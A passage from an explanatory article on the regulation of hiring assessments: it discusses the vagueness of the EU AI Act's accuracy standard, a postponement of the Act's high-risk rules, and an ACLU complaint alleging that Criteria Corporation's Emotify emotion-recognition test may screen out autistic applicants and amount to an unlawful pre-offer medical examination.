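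The Act does not specify what a hiring tool must predict accurately. A vendor could report how well its software predicts recruiters' past decisions, as some of the British providers in the ICO's audits may have done, and that figure could be high and correct. "Free of errors" is also a hard standard to apply to performance ratings when two supervisors' ratings correlate at .65. Much will depend on how regulators interpret these terms and how technical standards define them.

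The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for hiring tools until 2 December 2027.

### A complaint about an emotion test

On 6 October 2026 the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and its Northern California branch asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. The complaint focuses on Emotify and what it measures. Emotify is a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions.

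The ACLU alleges that these tasks closely resemble clinical tests for autism and related conditions, so the scores may screen out autistic applicants who could do the job well. The department would have to investigate before anyone could treat this as a finding. Criteria could answer part of the allegation by showing that the scores predict performance in the jobs employers use the test for, and that they do so equally well for autistic workers. Supervisors' ratings would be a poor measure of performance for that study, because supervisors may also mark people down for avoiding eye contact or small talk.

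Federal disability law and California law both forbid medical examinations and questions about disability before a conditional job offer. If Emotify is a medical examination, as the ACLU argues, an employer that used it before making such an offer could break the law even if its scores predicted performance perfectly. The Justice Department's opinion would not help that employer, because it interprets only Title VII.
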